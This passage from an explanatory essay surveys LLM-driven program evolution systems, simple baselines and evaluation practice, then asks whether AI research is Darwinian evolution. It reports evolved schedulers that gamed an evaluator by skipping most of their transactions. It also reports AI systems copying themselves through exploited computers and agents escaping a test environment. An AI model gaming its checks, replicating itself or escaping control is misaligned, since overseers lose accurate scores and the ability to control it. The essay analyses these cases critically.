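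| Google's Spanner database | 20% less unnecessary writing to storage |
| Rules for what a computer's cache should discard | Two days' work instead of months |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Training one of Klarna's large models | Twice as fast |

The list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. The size of each gain also depends on how good the earlier version was, which readers can't judge from a percentage. Still, running time and storage are easy to measure, and the company has little reason to keep using code that doesn't save it money. The claims are plausible, but they don't show how much of each gain came from the evolutionary loop.

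The 2026 account also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who has worked with Google on AlphaEvolve. He values it for quickly testing whether a suspected inequality has counterexamples, which helps mathematicians find proofs. According to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, so independent tests should now be easier.

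### What the user supplies

A user has to provide a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes the starting program as typically a naive solution. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up.

For other problems, the scoring function can take much longer to develop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and reward landscapes that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A textbook geometry problem already has an exact score, but in much of science and engineering, people discover what they forgot to specify only when the search returns something useless, as Karl Sims did with his falling creatures.

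The starting program can also contain more of the answer than it seems to. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), a single researcher with a home computer used a 400-line program and $27.72 of language model calls to fit a given number of circles of any size into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. He beat ten records on Packomania, a public database, by 2.4% to 5.4%, and the database accepted his results.

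Sander's log shows that the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. The model's edits raised the total score, which included two further targets, from 59.39 to 59.98. At least three quarters of the improvement on the old records therefore came from the starting program. Some of the records were also weak. The old record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, so anyone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing. The model contributed real ideas, such as starting from a hexagonal grid instead of random positions, but "ten records for $28" exaggerates what the evolutionary loop achieved.

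### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but other researchers have applied the same kind of loop to the program that does the improving. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an AI that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead tested whether changes helped.

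Their system evolves coding agents, each a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions and lets it work through a task in many steps. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers that have few offspring. That agent examines the record of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Low scorers stay in the archive because, like POET's older walkers, they may lead to something better.

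After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Useful changes included better editing tools, better handling of long inputs and a step where the agent reviews proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see whether they mattered. In one variant, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not use their improvements to make further ones. Another variant had no archive, and each agent built on the latest version. Both variants did worse than the full system.

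The language model never changed. The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues assume that getting better at coding makes an agent better at improving itself. This assumption is reasonable, because an agent's changes to its own code are a coding task, but it limits the method to coding.

*Hyperagents* (2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which produces the next version. The program can edit all of itself, so the procedure for making improvements can improve too, even if the task has nothing to do with programming. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says this approach led to gains in several fields and calls such systems "fully open-ended".

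That description seems too generous. A system that can edit everything may still run out of useful edits, and 80 rounds would be far too few to tell whether it will. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, found that existing self-improving agents mostly rely on fixed, human-designed loops. Hyperagents make part of such a loop editable but keep the archive-based exploration of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

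### Simple baselines

All these systems combine a capable language model with a search, so their results alone can't show which matters more. Google tested this by removing parts of AlphaEvolve. According to Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the technical report, results got significantly worse when the system kept returning to the initial program instead of building on earlier improvements. They also got worse with less context in the prompts, with only small models, with changes limited to a single function, and without evolution of the prompts.

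These tests suggest that every part of AlphaEvolve helps, but they don't compare it with a much simpler method on the same budget. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that comparison using ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, because they had no access to AlphaEvolve. They gave every method $20 per problem and models from the same Gemini family.

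Their simplest baseline samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best one. The other baseline works in generations and prompts the model with a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors. It doesn't use their scores until the end, so a bad program that runs is as likely to become a parent as a good one.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's list, and sampling in generations did so on six.

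| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
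| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its column is only for reference. But the last row shows that simple methods do not always come close to its results. None of the $20 searches got near 593. In their first answers, models usually build an arrangement of spheres from scratch instead of extending a known one.

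Gideoni and colleagues then kept the same search methods but rewrote the uncertainty inequality to make it easier to optimise and allowed a wider class of solutions. Because people had restated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Results also depended on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and advice about where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

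The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Sampling in generations beat a purpose-built system in six of ten machine-learning competitions, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten scheduling and routing problems like those in programming contests.

In one of their tests, ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and a third system designed agents for school mathematics competitions. All the chosen agents scored more than ten points lower on new questions than on those used to select them, and none beat the simple method of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had largely selected agents that were lucky on a small, noisy test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large to be luck alone, but part of it may come from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

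This resembles Li and Talwalkar's result in neural architecture search, except that here the random samples are good because of the model's training rather than a carefully prepared search space. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so small differences in their table mean little. They have strong evidence that complicated search adds less than its designers assumed, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing.

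### Budgets and rankings

A single run is a poor basis for ranking methods even when the budgets match. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three open systems on five tasks, using the same small OpenAI model throughout. OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve, while EvoX and AdaEvolve adapt their search as they run. The researchers ran each system on each task with 40 separate seeds, for 200 iterations per run. Papers in the field usually report one seed and at most three.

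The rankings changed with the number of seeds. On Cloudcast, a task of planning low-cost data transfers between computing centres, EvoX ranked last on one seed and first on the best of 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. Longer runs were often wasteful. AdaEvolve's best results on a scheduling task came from runs of only 40 iterations, so a user with a fixed budget would have done better to stop early and restart.

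This weakens many published comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions, but the ranking might change with more seeds or different run lengths.

### The scheduler that skipped its work

The scheduling task also produced the most striking score, although that score was worthless. Programs had to order 100 database transactions to finish as soon as possible, and the score was a million divided by one plus the total running time. The best legitimate program took 227 time units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve found a program that took 46 and scored 21,277.

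It did this by scheduling one transaction in each workload and skipping the other 99. The evaluator checked that the schedule ordered its transactions validly, but not that it included all of them. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap by leaving out about 45 transactions from one of its three workloads.

This is the same kind of failure as the evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list. It occurred even though the 2026 search used a language model that could describe what a scheduler is for to write the programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) reports a later audit of these runs, in which the 69 best distinct programs in one seed all used the exploit. Selection had spread it, as it would any change that raised the score. Three of the five scoring programs accepted candidates that skipped most of their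 task.

### Paying by the token

The token comparison corrects for unequal computing budgets. Researchers usually let evolutionary search and independent sampling write the same number of programs, but each request for an edit includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Oved and colleagues found that evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per program, depending on the task and method, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. The usual comparison therefore gives evolution about six times the computing budget.

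They replayed 600 logged runs and compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens. They also removed the programs that cheated.

| Task | Evolution's best score divided by sampling's |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| PRISM, a scheduler for language-model servers | 1.00 |

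AdaEvolve's lead in transaction scheduling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 after the audit. Evolution clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues think this is because repeated edits can keep improving a good arrangement, with each edit making the next one possible. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was nearly as good as an edit and much cheaper.

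The result depends on the model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's advantage on Cloudcast was 53% to 59%, and over three tasks it averaged 30%. The comparison also stopped when the pool of independent samples ran out. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so longer runs would probably have favoured evolution. These results suggest that selection over many generations sometimes helps a great deal, but researchers have to measure the benefit for each task and model.

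### An agent that runs its own search

In AlphaEvolve and systems modeled on it, a fixed algorithm chooses which earlier programs the model sees. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, find this odd because the systems are supposed to surpass human designs, yet people design the search. AgentDiscover gives that job to the model as well.

A coding agent works in an isolated environment with access to a database of every earlier idea, program and score. It chooses what to look up, runs its own experiments and writes its own tools. Before submitting a program, it has to name the idea behind it and predict the score. A server evaluates the program and returns the result. When the agent gets stuck, or when its growing record of the session makes each step too expensive, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent takes over with the database and tools but without the old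 agent's train of thought. An optional second agent reads the logs between sessions and writes advice on how to search.

After more than five attempts without progress, a fresh start made the next improvement more likely and larger. In 15 paired trials, agents that had read the advice beat the previous best score within two attempts 73% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that had not read it.

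AgentDiscover matched or beat four other systems on all 11 standard tasks, using the same model and at most 100 submissions. In an Anthropic test of writing the fastest possible program for a simulated processor, it spent $100 to produce a program that took 960 cycles, while the program from the best rival, EvoX, took 1,098. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests.

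Each of these figures comes from a single run, a practice Oved and colleagues warn about. The contests are also over, so the model may have learned from published solutions. But the processor result is hard to dismiss, because AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118.

Why it did better is less clear. On the same test, a rival called CORAL, which also lets agents direct the search, did worse than EvoX at every budget, so giving the agent control is not enough. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit their more efficient handling of memory, but say they have not analysed which search strategies the agents used. Another possible reason is that the agent can test ideas privately before submitting one. The simple baselines and ShinkaEvolve mostly prompt a model for a program and score the result, so the finding that search adds little to them may not apply to an agent that experiments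 first.

Whether AgentDiscover still counts as evolutionary depends partly on the definition. Programs descend from earlier programs, and the scores affect which ones have descendants. But an agent chooses the parents and has a reason for each change it makes, so the process looks more like a person working through a problem than like mutation in a population.

### Where the design input went

People now have to design less for each new problem. Deutsch's student had to invent a language for walking, and the NASA engineers had to devise commands for growing wire. A user of AlphaEvolve can write ordinary Python, and the same model will suggest edits for geometry, databases and chips. With each system, people have also changed which parts the search can alter and which stay fixed.

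| System | What the search can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | The rest of the program, the selection rules, the evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of code, and its own prompts | The selection rules, the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the archive and parent selection, the benchmarks |
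| AgentDiscover | The program, the agent's tools and the search strategy | The database and its rules, the evaluator |

But the model's training data is also a design input, and a far larger one than any it replaces. Comparisons with independent sampling give a rough idea of how much it matters. Oved and colleagues drew at most 8,000 independent samples for a task, and picking the best of 8,000 adds at most log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits, of information. In the weasel program, 13 bits would fix fewer than three of the 28 letters. With the main model, the best sample came within 5% of the evolved result on four of the five tasks. Apart from those 13 bits, everything in the sampled programs came from the model and the task description.

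This doesn't mean the training data contained the solutions. Nobody had published a 48-step method for complex 4-by-4 matrices or an arrangement of 593 spheres. Gideoni and colleagues also note that the Gemini models they used were trained on data only up to January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. In the terms of the argument about programmers, the searchable space came from human writing, so people still created it, though not with these problems in mind.

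The new systems succeed where genetic programming failed, but the main change is that the variation is no longer blind. They are therefore poor evidence on whether blind variation and selection can build complex software. To better test what search adds, researchers could train a model only on text from before some invention, give it the problem the invention solved, and compare evolution with independent sampling with the same amount of compute. If only the evolutionary search found the invention, selection would deserve much of the credit.

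Much of the human work now goes into the evaluator. AgentDiscover's designers keep it on a separate server, where the agent cannot read or change it, and they still had to repair several evaluators inherited from earlier work. On a signal-processing task, their system scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 after they closed its loopholes. All four rival systems had scored lower with the original evaluator, so the strongest search had also gained the most from the evaluator's faults.

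## Whether AI research meets the conditions for evolution

Human AI researchers, like the agents in AgentDiscover, usually have a reason for the changes they make. Whether their work still counts as evolution depends on how strict the definition is.

### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential minimal definition of evolution by natural selection in 1970. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, lists its three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce (heredity). None of these requires genes, so the definition can apply to anything that people or machines copy. AI research has at least four candidates.

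| Population | Copying | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A researcher uses an existing technique in a new system | Adjustments, additions and combinations | Researchers adopt some techniques and drop others |
| Code | A programmer copies a repository or imports a library | Edits | Users keep some versions and abandon others |
| Papers | Later papers restate and extend the ideas | New claims and experiments | Reviewers accept some papers, and readers use some of those |
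| Trained models | Someone copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Further training, or merging two models | Developers release some versions, and users choose among them |

Code and trained models fit the conditions best, because computers copy them almost exactly. Suppose ten people download an open model, train it further on different data and publish the results. If other programmers build on two of the ten and their versions keep the strengths of those two, the population has evolved by Lewontin's definition. A company's successive flagship models are a harder case. If the company trains each one from random weights, the new model inherits methods, code and data but nothing from the old weights.

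Papers fit the conditions for evolution worst. Honest researchers don't write a paper by copying an old one with small changes, so a paper is better seen as the record from which others copy a method. Methods do have descendants, but two laboratories can use the same name for techniques that differ in many details.

AI research therefore meets the conditions, but so do dog breeding and the market for consumer products. Boudry and Friederich use a finer classification by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithful the copying is, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since some spread better than others but nothing makes the copies vary.

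By this standard, AI development is also some way from the typical case. Animals inherit from one or two parents, whereas AI developers borrow from competitors and from decades-old work, which tangles the lines of descent. Developers also replace whole components at once instead of making small changes. Chance may matter a good deal too, since a method can spread because a famous laboratory published it or because it happens to suit the available chips. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is whether intelligent agents direct the process.

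### Research as blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge, including those from directed research, comes from "blind variation and selective retention". This process needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Blind variation can be systematic. A radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon moves regularly, but it is blind because it doesn't point more often at the places where ships are. Campbell's definition also excludes trials that use the direction of the previous error to correct the next attempt.

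The philosopher Karl Popper gave a similar account of science. A scientist starts with a problem, proposes a tentative theory, tries to eliminate its errors and ends up with a new problem. Popper thought that an animal may die from a wrong expectation, whereas a scientist can discard a wrong theory and survive. His scheme fits AI research fairly well, because benchmarks make it quick and cheap to find out that an idea fails. But Popper wanted scientists to look for the tests most likely to refute a theory. A benchmark used mainly to report high scores is a weaker filter, as the scheduler that skipped its transactions shows.

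Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, developed a version of Campbell's theory in which blindness comes in degrees. He gives each idea three values between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that the person would produce it at the outset, its eventual usefulness *u*, and how well the person knew in advance that it would be useful, *v*. The idea's "sightedness" is

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*,

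and its blindness is 1 − *s*. Suppose a researcher trains a model on more data, an obvious step that she has good reason to expect will help. With *p* = 0.9, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9, sightedness is about 0.65. If she instead tries an equally useful change on a hunch, with *p* and *v* both 0.1, it is 0.008. The measure works better for successes than for failures, because a useless idea scores zero however well the researcher understood it. People also seldom record *p* and *v* before they know the result.

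AI researchers sometimes work almost blindly. In 2020, the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tested several versions of one layer of the transformer and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers cannot see how deep-learning systems produce their results. They compare these engineers to plant breeders, who for most of history did not know how inheritance worked and who still sometimes irradiate seeds to see what grows.

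### What researchers can foresee

Much of AI research looks quite different from random variation. In 2015 Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft found that very deep neural networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the data used to train them. They reasoned that extra layers should do no harm if each layer could easily pass its input on unchanged. They added connections that made this easy and successfully trained a network of 152 layers. Because they designed the change to fix a fault they had diagnosed, it was far more likely to help than a random one.

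Researchers also combine ideas that have no common ancestor within the field. For example, many image generators use diffusion, a method that learns to remove noise step by step and draws on ideas from thermodynamics. Crossover could not have combined these ideas because it needs two parents in the same encoding.

Even gradient descent breaks Campbell's rule, because each error guides the next adjustment. An engineer who reads an error message before editing the code also breaks it.

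Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent agents can direct both variation and selection, and they consider control of selection more consequential. That makes sense because they are asking what traits AI systems will end up with, and a breeder who keeps only gentle dogs gets gentle dogs even if the mutations are random. In explaining how AI progress happens, directed variation matters at least as much, because it largely determines how many times a researcher fails before something works.

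### Campbell's reply

Campbell expected the objection about foresight. He replied that any shortcut around blind trial and error is itself knowledge first acquired through blind variation and selection. A person who looks for the door avoids walking into the wall, but the eyes that make this possible evolved. He added that such shortcuts contain variation and selection of their own, as when a person imagines several moves and rejects most of them. On this view, He et al. could diagnose their networks because earlier researchers had tried many things that failed.

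This reply makes the thesis very hard to test, because its defenders can call a researcher's failed guesses blind and attribute the successful ones to earlier selection. Dembski and Marks's "search for a search" has the same weakness, since it also moves the source of success back a step whenever someone identifies that source.

In particular cases, though, people can test whether selection produced the result. In the 1940s, many immunologists thought that a germ moulds antibodies to its own shape. Later experiments showed that the body already makes an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. The experiments could have come out the other way, so the claim that antibodies arise by selection was scientific.

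A similar test could work for AI research if it measured how blind researchers are now, leaving aside the origins of human intelligence. Before running experiments, researchers could record which of several changes they expect to help, then compare how their choices and random ones perform. If their choices did no better, the variation would be blind in the sense that matters here. Logs from AgentDiscover may already contain useful data, because its agents must predict a score before submitting each program.

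*Evolutionary Connectionism* discusses a related problem in biology. Evolution may be able to organise the development of organisms so that it produces useful variation in environments they have never met, or it may find only what suited past environments. If Campbell is right, researchers' foresight is also limited to what worked in the past. This leads to the testable prediction that foresight should fail most often on the problems least like earlier ones.

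### Separating selection from deliberate change

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides change in a population into two parts. Let *z* be a method's score, *w* the number of copies it leaves, and Δ*z* the average difference between the copies' scores and the original's. With a bar for an average over the original population, the change in the mean score is

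Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term measures selection, because its covariance is positive when better methods leave more copies. The second term is the average change made during copying, weighted by how many copies each method leaves.

Suppose a field has four methods, and whoever copies one also improves it by 4 points.

| Method | Score | Copies | Score of each copy |
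|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | – |
| B | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 24 |

The original mean is 15. If researchers had copied the methods without changing them, the new scores would have been 10, 20, 20 and 20. Their mean is 17.5, so selection contributes 2.5. Modification adds another 4, raising the mean to 21.5. Selection accounts for about 38% of the total gain of 6.5, and modification for about 62%.

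If mutation is blind, the second term is usually close to zero or negative, because most random changes to a working design have no effect or make it worse. A large positive second term therefore suggests that people or programs are directing the changes toward improvement.

But the result depends on what counts as a member of the population. Suppose each researcher in the example had privately tried four changes, worth −4, 0, 0 and +4 points, and published only the best. The average change is then zero, and the entire 4-point improvement comes from selection among the changes. An observer who saw only the published methods would attribute it to deliberate modification. Campbell would say that much of what looks like foresight is hidden selection of this kind. Researchers can use the equation to check this if someone records all the changes tried, including the unpublished ones.

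The equation also requires every new method to have a parent. If someone adds a fifth method that was designed from scratch and scores 40, the mean rises by 3.7 points to 25.2, and neither term accounts for the increase. Methods with several parents are easier to include, but someone has to decide how much credit each parent gets.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled how much faster a population adapts when its members can change deliberately. Each individual chooses between two actions and takes the first with an inherited probability *f*. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise the second does. Those who chose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* = *p*, because a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time it is wrong. The growth lost by any other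 behaviour is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is 0.19, so the lineage grows about 18% less per generation than the best one. After ten typical generations, it is about a seventh the size of the best lineage.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of removing this loss. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only as well-adapted lineages spread, which can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learn. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

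That ranking is not very surprising, since each process adds something helpful to the one before. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed from trying *n* variants grows roughly as 2 ln *n*, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. If the individuals judge their variants by the wrong standard, trying more of them brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection on actual results can eventually correct this, but it may be slow.

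### The dispute over evolvable AI

People still do most of the copying and selecting in AI research. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems might soon evolve by themselves. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels works on AI and robotics. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is a contained example of an ecosystem scenario, and they expect counterparts of its parasites and cheats to appear among self-copying AI systems.

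They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. Such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In terms of Price's equation, their evolution would combine selection with a large modification term.

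Boudry answered with a short commentary in PNAS and a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts the distinction but thinks that all present AI belongs on the breeder's side. He and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that whether its agents reproduce depends mainly on how well they solve benchmark tasks that people chose. He is right about the selection, although the agents, unlike domesticated animals, produce their own variation.

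The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Anyone can copy and alter an open model, and Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry points out that thousands of farmers following their own preferences produced most crops and dog breeds without a central plan. By his criterion, a model that people spread because it is addictive is still domesticated, since people choose to copy it.

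Müller and colleagues' stronger argument is that farmers selected for milk or fur, which didn't affect their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence that agents that can run commands and copy files will stay controllable.

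Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. For example, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible.

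In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. A reader of that essay objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control, but it would count as evolution only if the agents left copies that differed, passed on their differences and spread at different rates. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* similarly distinguishes a program that improves itself from one that replicates.

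Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to settle such cases by inspection. They would check whether a system can:

- create new copies or instances of itself;
- pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code;
- vary them, for example by rewriting or further training;
- gain or lose from some selection pressure, such as benchmarks, sales or evading removal;
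- act on an outside environment, such as the web or a cloud service.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly meets the middle three conditions, but a fixed program selects which of its agents produce offspring. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which prompts, memories and model versions descend from which. With these records and a score for each version, researchers could calculate both terms of Price's equation for real AI systems instead of invented ones.

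### Change without offspring

All these arguments depend on a population with parents and offspring, which the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks current AI mostly lacks. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes large language models as showing "persistence without descent", because they accumulate changes without reproducing. Developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps improvements acquired earlier, much as in Lamarckian inheritance.

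This description fits a company's own product line better than it fits open models, which can have many descendants at once. If a company updates a single model by 4 points a year, the whole gain comes from modification because there are no variants to select among. But if it trains ten candidates and releases the best, selection happens within the company.

Rainey is mainly interested in whether humans and AI could become parts of a new kind of evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. For that to happen, the combination itself would have to have offspring. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes a deliberately simple way this could work, in which children receive devices carrying algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Families would then pass down their AI along with their genes, and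 selection could act on the two together.

In his later article, Rainey applies the idea to businesses. Companies differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire staff to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and the market could favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. An AI laboratory organised this way would itself meet Lewontin's conditions, as would the methods and models it produces.

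## Studies of how AI methods and other technologies improve

AI research can meet Lewontin's conditions even if most of its progress comes from people who understand what they are changing. To tell how much selection and understanding each contribute, researchers need either a record of failed attempts as well as successes, or an experiment that keeps people from using what they know. Some studies of simple technologies have one or the other, and recent work on AI partly meets this requirement.

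### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues asked French university students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and putting them off balance in the right direction gives it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their results.

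On their final attempts, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students 145.7, which closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum of about 154. Each student also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so the wheels improved without the students understanding them any better.

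In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one covering both the hub and the balance. Those who inherited a theory about only one of these understood that one better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other.

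Critics pointed out that one of the test's three answers, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of these critics describes how a group in Lyon rebuilt the wheel and used a longer test without that option. This time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) reports the same pattern when people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. These repeats are a stronger objection than the flaw in the test, because the flaw would have lowered every generation's score and so made a rise in understanding smaller, but not necessarily hidden it.

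The students' attempts were not blind either. The researcher Olivier Morin points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the students avoided changes that would have made both the start and the speed worse.

Even if understanding rises with performance, it may be a result of better wheels rather than their cause. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, addressed this by varying whether understanding could help. In two experiments, they put 900 people into chains of five. Some set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same equations, but weren't told about a wheel. The rest moved sliders whose settings had random payoffs, so knowing one payoff didn't help predict any other.

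The random version is a small example of the patternless landscapes in the no-free-lunch theorems. People could only guess, keep what worked and pass it on. Payoffs still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum payoff was 40 pence, so improvement does not require understanding.

Understanding did help, though. People whose sliders followed the wheel's equations earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with random payoffs. Part of this was luck, because people tend to try symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel with equal weights always rolls. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight heavier and rewarded slow wheels, which removed that head start. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, most of it in the first three generations. A rough idea of what matters seems to help people find roughly good settings, but it seems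 less useful for the small adjustments that follow. Watching the wheel made no measurable difference in either experiment.

The task had only 20,736 possible settings and a fixed best answer, so it was much simpler than most technologies. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in Current Biology, draws a similar conclusion from a study of Hadza hunters, who make sophisticated bows without fully understanding how they work.

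### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

The students in each chain could copy only one predecessor, whereas programmers can copy anyone who has published code and can see which programs work best. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied this using 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly. Once the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could read and reuse its code. The 47,967 entries therefore include the failures, which published research mostly leaves out.

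The winning programs scored on average 40 times better than the first entries. Only about 6% of entries took the lead, and only 3.8% had at least half of their lines new. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader.

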